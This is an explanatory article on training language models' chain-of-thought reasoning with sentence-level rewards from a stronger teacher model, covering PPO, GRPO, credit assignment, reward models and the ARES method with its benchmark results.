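# Sentence-level rewards from a stronger AI model for training chain-of-thought reasoning

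## Chains of thought, rewards and the problem of assigning credit

Sentence-level reward from a stronger model is a method for training language models to reason. The model being trained (the student, or policy) writes out its reasoning before it answers. A stronger model (the teacher) scores each sentence of that reasoning, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring sentences more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning on language models more commonly uses a single judgement of the complete answer, which may come from a person, another AI model or a program that checks the result.

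### Reasoning in writing

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample questions in its prompt came with only their answers. When the samples also included worked reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

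Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, from 16% to 47%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it has since become a standard way of prompting. In 2022 the gains appeared only in models of about 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical chains. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that a model of 7 billion parameters reached 88.2% on the same benchmark after extra training on mathematics and reinforcement learning on its chains of thought.

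Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, one in which the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and one in which it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than prompting without any chain. Extra computation alone therefore did not explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, and the steps had to come before the answer to help. If the content of the steps affects the answer, it makes sense to try to train them.

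### How a score changes the student

Training begins with a *rollout*, one complete answer that the student produces token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rollout receives a score, and the algorithm then adjusts the student's parameters to make the tokens of a good rollout more likely and those of a bad one less likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that, in the simplest setting, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on example text, except that each response is weighted by its reward.

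Raw reward is a clumsy weight, though. If every rollout earns something, the update pushes all of them up, the worst included. Algorithms therefore work with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action did than expected. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For a language model the state s is the question plus everything written so far, and the action a is the next token. V(s) is the reward the student can expect if it carries on from s in its usual way. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first writes a and then carries on as usual. The update follows the average of

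Â(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the student writes a after s, the symbol ∇ log π stands for the change in parameters that raises this probability, and the hat on A marks an estimate. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.

The two algorithms that dominate this literature differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for robot control and video games. PPO usually trains a second network to predict V at each point, so different tokens in one rollout can get different advantages. It also limits each update by clipping the objective. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving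 it further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the second network, which is typically about as large as the student and is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper's runs), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the usual form, every token of an answer gets the result as its advantage. For example, if one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of the correct answer gets +1.73 and each token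 of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal, a weakness that *VeriGate* (2026) highlights.

### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on people's comparisons of answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on the rankings. The model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. It is fitted so that σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, estimates the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2. If r₁ is 2 higher than r₂, the estimated probability is about 88%. PPO trained the student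 on r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each answer received one reward, which ended the episode.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method but replaces the human raters with an AI model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 Large pick the better of two answers and used its choices to train a much smaller student from the same family. Human evaluators preferred the student's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team also tried a version with no separate reward model, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This showed that a model's direct ratings can serve as the reward, but the tasks were summarization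 and dialogue, so the result is weak evidence about long mathematical arguments.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no judge of quality, because a program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats DeepSeek-R1 as the breakthrough in RLVR because GRPO with binary rewards for correctness produced a model that reasons at length.

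### One zero for a whole solution

Suppose a student has to solve this problem. A school buys 12 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 60 pencils and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many does each class get? The student writes:

1. Twelve boxes of 24 pencils make 288 pencils.
2. After giving away 60, the school has 218 left.
3. Shared among 6 classes, that is a little over 36 each.
4. So each class gets 36 pencils.

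The right answer is 38, so the checking program returns 0 for this solution. The only arithmetic error is in sentence 2. Sentence 1 is correct, and sentence 3 correctly divides a number that was already wrong. Nobody could tell from the 0 which sentence contains the error. In a GRPO group of four solutions with one success, all four sentences of this solution get the same advantage of −0.58, so the update discourages the correct multiplication as strongly as the faulty subtraction.

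True advantages would be quite different. Suppose each sentence is one action, and the student reaches the right answer 80% of the time after sentence 1 but only 5% of the time after the slip in sentence 2. The advantage of sentence 2 is then 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75. The student writes sentence 1 nearly every time, so that sentence barely changes the chance of a right answer and its advantage is near zero. Sentence 3 also has an advantage near zero, because the chance has already fallen and sentence 3 barely changes it.

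Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is the *credit assignment* problem. Schulman and colleagues (2015) trace the name to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. In a longer sequence, the effect of each action is harder to separate from the effects of the others, so estimates of it are noisier. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for a solution to simple word problems at the level of GSM8K and over 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with an average of some 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 contest. At 25 tokens a sentence, DeepSeek-R1's average is roughly 900 sentences for a single reward of 1 or 0.

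Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, to wrong answers. They judged 46% of them almost correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. A reward based only on the final answer would be zero for both groups, even though the failures are very different. Of 50 chains with correct answers, two had reached them by coincidence. The sample is small and the model dates from 2022, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

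One score per answer can teach a model to reason, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Zhang argues that uniform credit remains usable for a single piece of reasoning because only a few decisions in a solution are critical. Comparing rollouts within a group also separates good steps from bad ones to some extent. In the pencil example, if all four rollouts open with sentence 1 word for word, the push up from the one success and the pushes down from the three failures roughly cancel (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0). The slip occurs only in failures, so it gets a net push down. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* gives a proof that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with one reward per answer is equivalent to an objective that rewards steps, with the step rewards estimated from the sampled group. However, the cancelling in the example depends on rollouts that share their wording, and long solutions soon diverge.

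PPO can turn a final reward of 0 into separate credit for each token by using the network that predicts V, but Zhang calls an accurate network of this kind notoriously difficult to train at the scale of language models. Feedback on single steps provides information that these algorithms would otherwise have to infer from many samples.

### Units and sources

A reward can be assigned to a whole answer, a paragraph, a sentence or a single token. A token is the unit that the algorithm updates, but it is often too small to judge. For example, the "2" in "218" is neither right nor wrong by itself. A sentence usually contains one claim or calculation. A paragraph may contain several, some good and some bad, but scoring by paragraph requires far fewer scores on a chain of 900 sentences. A unit of reasoning with its own score is called a *step*, which here usually means a sentence or a short paragraph.

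An *outcome reward* is a single score for the complete answer, and an outcome reward model (ORM) produces such scores. A *process reward* also depends on the intermediate steps, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Either kind of model can be trained for the task or only prompted to do it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes final-answer error from trace error, which means mistakes in the reasoning. It recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

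Process rewards need no new training algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores the end of every step. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses the same loss function for outcome and process rewards, and changes only how finely the advantage varies along the answer.

The source of feedback doesn't determine whether it applies to whole answers or individual steps. People can rank whole answers, as in the familiar form of RLHF, or mark individual steps, and an AI model can do either. Even a program that checks only final answers can be used to score steps. In Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, the system samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

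| Source | Feedback on the whole answer | Feedback on each step |
|---|---|---|
| People | Contractors rank complete answers | Annotators mark each step |
| AI model | A model picks the better answer, or rates one from 1 to 10 | A teacher scores each sentence |
| Program | A checker compares the final answer with the known one | A checker counts how many continuations from the step succeed |

A team that replaces human rankings with a teacher model's sentence scores changes both the source of the reward and the unit of text it applies to. If the student model improves, the cause may be the finer unit or the teacher's greater knowledge. Separating the two requires a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

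### From ranked answers to scored sentences

InstructGPT made ranked answers the standard form of feedback in 2022. Later that year, AI models began to do some of the ranking in work by Bai and others, which Lee and colleagues credit as the first reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This feedback still applied to whole answers. Feedback on individual steps came from work on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* followed with a model rewarded for each correct step. OpenAI presented this as an advance in alignment too, since it directly trains the model to reason in ways that people endorse. Scoring by a teacher model combines the AI judge of RLAIF with the step-by-step feedback of process supervision. ARES, in which a stronger model scores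 every sentence, is one example. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 did well with a reward that only checked the final answer, but work on finer credit has still grown. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 46 of them deal wholly or partly with agents, which act over many turns, so that one final reward has to cover even more steps.

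## What ranking whole answers leaves out

A ranking records which of two answers is better, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each. Developers usually get the numbers by fitting a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The formula behind the fit is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a statistical treatment of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their qualities:

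P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

To fit the reward model, developers collect pairs with a known winner and adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Suppose A has beaten B, and the model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. It puts A's chance of winning at 69%, so the loss is 0.37. The gradient pushes r(A) up and r(B) down with a strength of 0.31, which is 1 minus 0.69. If A's reward were already 3 higher than B's, A's chance of winning would be 95% and the push would be only 0.05.

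This fit depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model learns how an answer compares with others but not whether it is good. If both answers to a maths problem are wrong and the annotator has to choose, one of them is still labelled as better.

The number also applies to the whole answer. In the set-up that Lee and colleagues describe, it is given only at the last token, so the total reward still to come is the same at the first word as at the last.

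### A losing answer with one mistake

Suppose a cinema sells 140 adult tickets at £9 and 85 child tickets at £6, and the student has to work out the takings. Answer A reasons that 225 tickets at £6 would bring in £1,350, that the adults pay £3 more each, which adds £420, and that the total is £1,770. This is correct. Answer B takes a different route, and a teacher scores each of its sentences from 0 to 1:

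| Answer B | Teacher's score |
|---|---|
| The adult tickets bring in 140 × £9 = £1,260. | 0.9 |
| The child tickets bring in 85 × £6 = £510. | 0.8 |
| The takings are the sum of these two amounts. | 0.8 |
| £1,260 + £510 = £1,670, so the cinema takes £1,670. | 0.1 |

An annotator who compares the two answers picks A. The annotator may well have noticed the faulty addition, but the comparison records only the winner. In a GRPO group of these two answers, all of A gets an advantage of +1 and all of B gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. B's correct multiplications are penalized too, as the correct first sentence was in the pencil example.

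The teacher's scores average 0.65. The first three sentences are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15 above that average, and the last is 0.55 below it. An algorithm that used these differences as advantages would make the sound sentences more likely and the mistaken one less likely. ARES tries to recover this detail by scoring sentences instead of ranking answers.

A comparison of two answers carries at most one bit of information. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to 18.5 bits, but all of that information is about whole answers. Marking each of B's four sentences right or wrong takes four bits and shows which sentence contains the mistake.

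### What comparisons do well

The example assumes that the teacher's scores are right, but there are good reasons to trust a comparison more than a score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) describes the trade-off for human raters. Scores can be more informative, since a rating out of 100 distinguishes 100 levels and a list of scores can be turned into a ranking. But some raters are harsher than others, and the same rater can drift over time. Comparisons need no agreed scale. Across a variety of tasks, the paper found that individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for the same number of judgements, the better method depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on how many items there are to judge.

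AI judges have a similar problem with scales. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it saw both answers together, 3.9% tied. When it preferred one answer, it agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time using scores and 81.1% using comparisons. The model could detect a difference between the answers in many of the pairs that tied on scores. Where the reference labels favoured one answer in these pairs, direct comparison nearly always produced a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were correct. However, the sample included 500 easy control pairs, and the advantage of comparison did not hold in every stricter test with four answers to choose from.

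Coarse scores are probably less of a problem for finding a mistake than for ranking two good answers. In the cinema example, it matters little whether a sound sentence gets 0.9 or 0.8, as long as the faulty one scores much lower.

Comparisons have their own biases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when an answer included superficial features that an AI judge likes, preferences between two answers flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. The order of the answers also matters. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two candidates, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest model in the family did so 56% of the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that AI preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A judge may then have to compare every pair to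 produce a ranking. For a group of 64 answers, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, this would require 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores.

With enough rollouts, the cancelling seen in the pencil example also recovers some of the detail that a single ranking loses. Suppose a harmless sentence appears in answers that win half their comparisons, and count each win as +1 and each loss as −1. Its credit should be 0, but after a single loss the estimate is −1. After four comparisons the estimate is typically off by 0.5, and after 100 by 0.1, because halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A slip whose answers lose 90% of the time has an average of −0.8, which is easy to tell from 0 after 100 comparisons but not after four. A reliable teacher could tell the two sentences apart on first reading.

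### People who mark the errors

Human annotators can mark parts of an answer instead of ranking the whole. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this on questions that need a paragraph-length answer based on supplied passages. Their annotators looked for three kinds of error, each with its own unit:

| Error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators |
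|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, so the team used larger units. The team trained one reward model for each kind of error. During PPO training, each part of a sentence received +1 or −1 for relevance, each sentence received +1 or −1 for factual accuracy, and the whole answer received a score for completeness. The weights for these three rewards were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

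For comparison, the same annotators ranked pairs drawn from four answers to each question, and the team trained an ordinary preference model on these rankings. That model picked the answer people preferred 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. The completeness model, which also compared whole answers but for only one specific fault, reached 70.9%. The preference model's low accuracy therefore seems to come at least partly from asking for one overall verdict on answers with several different faults.

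The student trained on marked errors made fewer factual and relevance errors than the one trained on rankings. The ranking-trained student was more factually accurate than the starting model but worse on relevance. Yet when annotators compared the two students' overall answers to 200 test questions, they preferred the student trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the ranking-trained student on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. Both students also had under a billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

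This experiment changed two things at once, because the annotators who marked errors also named the type of error. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolates the effect of how much text each reward covers. They trained GPT-2 Large to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector for every reward. One version received a single score for the complete text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. These differences add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so the total reward matches the single score apart from a constant, and only its distribution over the text changes.

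With sentence rewards, toxicity fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single score and 0.192 for the untrained model. It also fell faster during training, and the text was more fluent. The comparison is not exact, because the team tuned each version's settings separately, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long. The result is still good evidence that a finer reward can help even when it adds no new knowledge. However, it may not carry over to reasoning, because toxicity can often be traced to particular words, while a step in an argument may be wrong only in relation to something several sentences earlier.

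### Cheaper feedback, mostly used for rankings

In Wu and colleagues' study, human annotators took about six minutes per question, at an average cost of $1.65, whether they were marking errors in one answer or ranking four. AI feedback is much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, and the same comparison by GPT-4 cost $0.06 at 2023 prices. The GPT-4 cost includes writing out its reasoning and judging each pair in both orders.

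| Rater and task | Cost | What the feedback describes |
|---|---|---|
| Person compares two summaries | $0.67 per pair | Whole answers |
| AI model compares two summaries | $0.06 per pair | Whole answers |
| Person compares four long answers in pairs | $1.65 per question | Whole answers |
| Person marks the errors in one long answer | $1.65 per question | Parts of sentences, sentences and the whole answer |

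The saving matters most for long chains of thought. At the same prices, a person paid by the word would cost about $37 to read one 23,000-token chain, the average length that Zhang reports for DeepSeek-R1 on a hard contest. GPT-4 could read it for about $0.70 and write 900 short scores for about another $0.30, if it scored every sentence in a single pass. If each sentence needed a separate call that included all the preceding text, the cost would be about $310 without any discount for repeated text, far more than the human reader. Per-sentence feedback from a teacher is therefore affordable only if the scoring avoids paying full price to reread the preceding text for every sentence.

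Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace people in giving fine-grained feedback. In RLAIF, however, the AI judge typically produces preferences between answers, according to *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards (Wu, 2025).

AI preferences can be about as reliable as human ones. In the study by Lee and colleagues, labels from PaLM 2 Large matched human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another (73% to 77%). Labels from the smallest model matched 63% of the time, so the stronger teacher gave better labels. In dialogue, 88% of responses were harmless from students trained on AI preferences, compared with 76% from those trained on human preferences. Part of the gain on summaries came from length, and a single reward cannot separate a preference for more text from a preference for better content.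 Correcting for length lowered both win rates over the baseline by 12 points, to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback.

In the same team's variant without a reward model, the algorithm averages the ten possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability that the labelling model assigns to it, instead of using the single rating the model would write down. If the model assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4, which the algorithm then rescales to between −1 and 1. This should avoid many of the ties that Landesberg found with whole-number scores.

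Direct scores worked at least as well as comparisons here. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the rater for both methods, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids the information loss from training a separate reward model, and that the rater judges the student's current answers, whereas a reward model learns from old ones and becomes outdated as the student changes. The result weakens the argument that AI judges should only compare answers. But each answer still received one number, and the paper leaves finer credit assignment to future work.

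### Sentence rewards from whole-answer preferences

Developers already have large collections of ranked answers, so extracting sentence rewards from them would be convenient. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* by changing how the reward model computes its single score for each answer.

A separate program splits the answer into sentences, and the reward model gives an output at the end of each one. That output reflects everything up to that point, so a sentence's reward is the output at its end minus the output at its start. Suppose the outputs for the cinema answer B are 0 after the question and 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.9 after the four sentences. The sentence rewards are then 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −2.0.

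The model next combines the sentence rewards into a weighted sum, which gives the answer a score that the Bradley-Terry loss can compare with another answer's. If every sentence had the same weight, the intermediate outputs would cancel, leaving only the last output minus the first. The first output depends only on the question, so it is the same for both answers and would drop out of the comparison too. This would leave an ordinary whole-answer model, and training would not shape its intermediate outputs. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the model learn the weights through an attention mechanism, which gives a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the full answer. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, answer B would score −0.83.

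On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points that the paper reports as 2.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. Learned weights without the subtraction reached 79.8%, so the weighting accounts for more of the improvement than the sentence differences do. RewardBench checks only the combined score, so a model can choose the right answer without giving the right reward to each sentence.

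Training a student is a more direct test. On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared the trained students with their starting models. The most useful baseline used the same sentence-level reward model but gave the student only the combined score, so the reward came from the same source but applied to the whole answer instead of each sentence. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

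| Reward given to the student | 3B student: win rate | 3B: length-controlled | 8B student: win rate | 8B: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary whole-answer model | 71.6% | 56.0% | 69.3% | 59.7% |
| Sentence-level model, combined score | 77.3% | 60.3% | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| Sentence-level model, separate rewards | 78.4% | 60.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |

For the 3-billion-parameter student, nearly all the improvement came from the better reward model, and rewarding each sentence separately added almost nothing. An appendix table even lists a length-controlled rate of 58.8% for what appears to be the same configuration. For the 8-billion-parameter student, rewarding sentences separately added 8 points to the length-controlled rate. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, a model that rewards single tokens was slightly ahead of the sentence-level method for the larger student, 63.8% to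 63.0%. The paper used only one random seed, so gaps this small mean little.

These benchmarks test general instruction-following. The sentence rewards only partly protect sound steps in a bad answer from being penalised, because each token's advantage includes the weighted rewards of its own sentence and all later ones. In the cinema example, the correct first sentence would get −0.83 and the slip −1.00, before any normalisation.

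Qiu and colleagues describe their training data, UltraFeedback, as human preferences, but the title of the paper that introduced it includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback". Their method therefore infers sentence rewards from an AI judge's comparisons of whole answers, although a capable judge could have scored the sentences directly.

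## A stronger model scores every sentence: the ARES method

Byun, Chun and colleagues (2024) designed ARES to avoid the main drawback of ranking answers, which is that the good parts of a losing answer get no credit. The method is named for its alternation between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. First, a stronger model, the teacher, scores each sentence of the student's reasoning, and PPO trains the student on the scores. The teacher then rewrites the faulty sentences, and supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the rewritten text. The cycle can then repeat.

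### The students and their tasks

The students come from an earlier system, Multimodal-CoT, which answers questions about text and pictures. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system, which consists of two models of the same size. One writes the chain of thought, which both papers call a *rationale*. The other reads the question and the rationale and picks an answer. Byun and colleagues trained the model that writes the rationale, in versions of 251 million and 790 million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

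They used two benchmarks. ScienceQA, which *Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced, has about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, most of them with a written explanation of the answer. A-OKVQA has roughly 25,000 questions about pictures that also require some knowledge of the world.

Writing rationales can lower the accuracy of models this small. Zhang and colleagues found that a text-only model scored 81.63% on ScienceQA when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first. They then read 50 wrong answers from a version that used one model to write the rationale and another to answer. In 56% of them, the rationale contained invented facts, such as which poles of two magnets faced each other in a picture the model was not given. Once the models received image features, the two-model system scored 85.31%, compared with 82.62% for answering directly. Better rationales therefore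 seemed a promising way to raise accuracy.

### How the teacher scores a rationale

The student samples four rationales for each training question. The teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, receives the question, the options, any hint or picture, the correct answer, and the rationale split into sentences. It scores each sentence from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The training program subtracts 0.5 from each score to get the reward.

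| Score | Meaning in the teacher's prompt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Completely incorrect, or a repeat of an earlier sentence | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Neutral, such as an opening thought or a true statement that guides later guesses | 0 |
| 1.0 | Correct or relevant | +0.5 |

The prompt also tells the teacher that a rationale may reach the answer by elimination, or may include true statements that at first seem unrelated to it.

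One request returns scores for all the sentences in a rationale, so the model doesn't have to process the text again for each score. Even so, with four rationales for each of ScienceQA's 12,000 training questions, a round takes about 48,000 requests. Byun and colleagues chose Haiku because it cost about a twentieth as much as the leading models of the time.

The teacher scores all the sentences at once, with the complete rationale as input, so a later mistake could affect the score of an earlier sentence. The paper's equations don't include this effect, because in them the reward for a sentence depends only on the question, the earlier sentences and the sentence itself.

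Byun and colleagues say the score measures how much a sentence helps to solve the problem, but the prompt's scale depends more on whether the sentence is correct and relevant. For example, the opening multiplication in the pencil problem has a true advantage near zero, yet a teacher using this prompt would probably score it close to 1.0. PPO can correct for this only if its value network learns to predict a high score at that step.

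### The training objective

PPO trains the student to maximise the expected sum of the sentence rewards:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(x, s₍<t₎, sₜ) ].

Here x is the question, sₜ is sentence number t, s₍<t₎ stands for the sentences before it, and r is the teacher's score minus 0.5. A discount factor γ below 1 would make later sentences count for less, but ARES sets γ to 1.0, so every sentence has the same weight.

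In the cinema example, Answer B's scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 become rewards of +0.4, +0.3, +0.3 and −0.4. The total is +0.6, even though the answer is wrong. A correct last sentence with a score of 0.9 would have made the total +1.4. Because the objective is a sum, any extra sentence that scores above 0.5 also raises the total.

Byun and colleagues treat each sentence as a single action, so the quantity that PPO increases is the average of

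[ π(sₜ | x, s₍<t₎) / π_old(sₜ | x, s₍<t₎) ] × Âₜ.

The fraction is the whole sentence's probability under the current student divided by its probability under the older version. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If each of 20 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the sentence becomes 22% more likely, which is beyond the team's 20% clipping range. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was very light, with an initial coefficient of 0.0001.

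### Why ask the teacher directly

A more common approach is to collect scores for single steps and train a reward model on them. Byun and colleagues skip the reward model to save the work of training it and to avoid the problem Lee and colleagues raised, that a reward model becomes outdated as the student changes. A capable general-purpose model should cope better with unfamiliar text.

That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how accurate Haiku's scores were, either at the start or after the student had changed. The scores also become slightly outdated during training. In the instructions published with the *ARES* code, the student generates its rationales first, and training pauses until the scores arrive. PPO then appears to make ten passes over the same scored text for the smaller student, so by the last pass the student may no longer write the way it did when the text was scored.

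### What the student wrote after reinforcement learning

The published examples show both useful changes and damage:

| Question | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Which of rain, water in a fishbowl and a hammer is a solid? | Nothing | Explains why the first two are liquids and the hammer is a solid, then goes over all three again |
| Which of two sentences is compound? | Identifies the compound sentence and explains its structure | Also explains why the other sentence is not compound |
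| What is the tense of "Mona will print her name with care"? | Says it is the future tense and explains why | Repeats the last sentence of the explanation twice, then wrongly says that the verb ends in -s |
| What is the volume of a large soup pot? | Says that 7 litres is the better estimate and 7 millilitres is too little | Breaks off just before the number |

The student had learned to leave some rationales blank because about 9.5% of ScienceQA questions come without an explanation. A blank rationale earns zero reward, so the student gains by writing anything that the teacher rates above neutral overall. Rejecting the wrong options is also a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question, and each rejection adds a sentence that can earn a reward.

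The repetition is harder to explain, since the prompt tells the teacher to give a repeated sentence 0.0. Byun and colleagues attribute it to the instability of reinforcement learning, which needs careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate. The weak penalty for drifting may have contributed. The teacher may also have missed some repeats because they were slightly reworded. In the hammer example, the second explanation of the fishbowl is almost the same as the first, except that the water is "put" into another container instead of poured.

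### The correction stage

A score for a whole sentence doesn't identify which part of it was wrong. In the soup pot example, the student wrote "The better estimate for the volume of a large soup pot is" and stopped. The teacher should give this a low score, and PPO then makes the whole sentence less likely, even though every word was fine and the only fault was stopping too soon. A single reward for a whole answer creates the same credit assignment problem among its sentences.

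A negative reward also contains no information about what should have come next. It shifts probability from the broken sentence to whatever else the student was likely to write. A positive reward would help if one of the other three rationales happened to finish the sentence properly, but the student would have no good example to learn from if all four broke off.

In the correction stage, the teacher receives the question, the options, the hint, the correct answer and the student's rationale, and writes a corrected version. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student to produce each token of that version, including "7 litres" if the corrected sentence ends that way.

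The prompt tells the teacher to keep correct sentences and opening thoughts unchanged, to repair grammar and unfinished sentences, and to correct false statements instead of deleting them. The teacher should use only the information provided. A short program removes exact repeats beforehand, because even GPT-4 had trouble removing them from the middle of a rationale.

The teacher sometimes rewrote much more than the prompt allowed. In one example, the student correctly wrote that the north pole of one magnet was nearest the south pole of another, but concluded that they would repel. The teacher replaced all eight sentences with three of its own, dropping the opening thoughts. In another, the student's account of the capital of South Carolina was full of errors. The teacher's version correctly named Columbia, but also called it the largest city in the state, although Charleston has more people.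 The question did not contain that claim, and the student would have learned it along with the rest.

The correction stage can therefore teach the student facts and phrasing that it would never have produced on its own, whereas a score can only favour or discourage text it has already produced. Much of this stage amounts to distillation, the usual term for training a small model on a larger model's text.

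Byun and colleagues present the stage mainly as a way to stabilise training. OpenAI dealt with similar damage in InstructGPT by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the PPO updates. Byun and colleagues object that this keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour, whereas training on corrections of its new output lets it keep changing.

### Results

The team ran two full rounds of scoring and correction on ScienceQA and one on A-OKVQA. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons with Multimodal-CoT:

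| Benchmark | Student | Multimodal-CoT | ARES | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 251M | 85.95% | 88.38% | 2.43 |
| ScienceQA | 790M | 90.26% | 91.09% | 0.83 |
| A-OKVQA | 251M | 60.96% | 65.41% | 4.45 |
| A-OKVQA | 790M | 65.68% | 68.03% | 2.35 |

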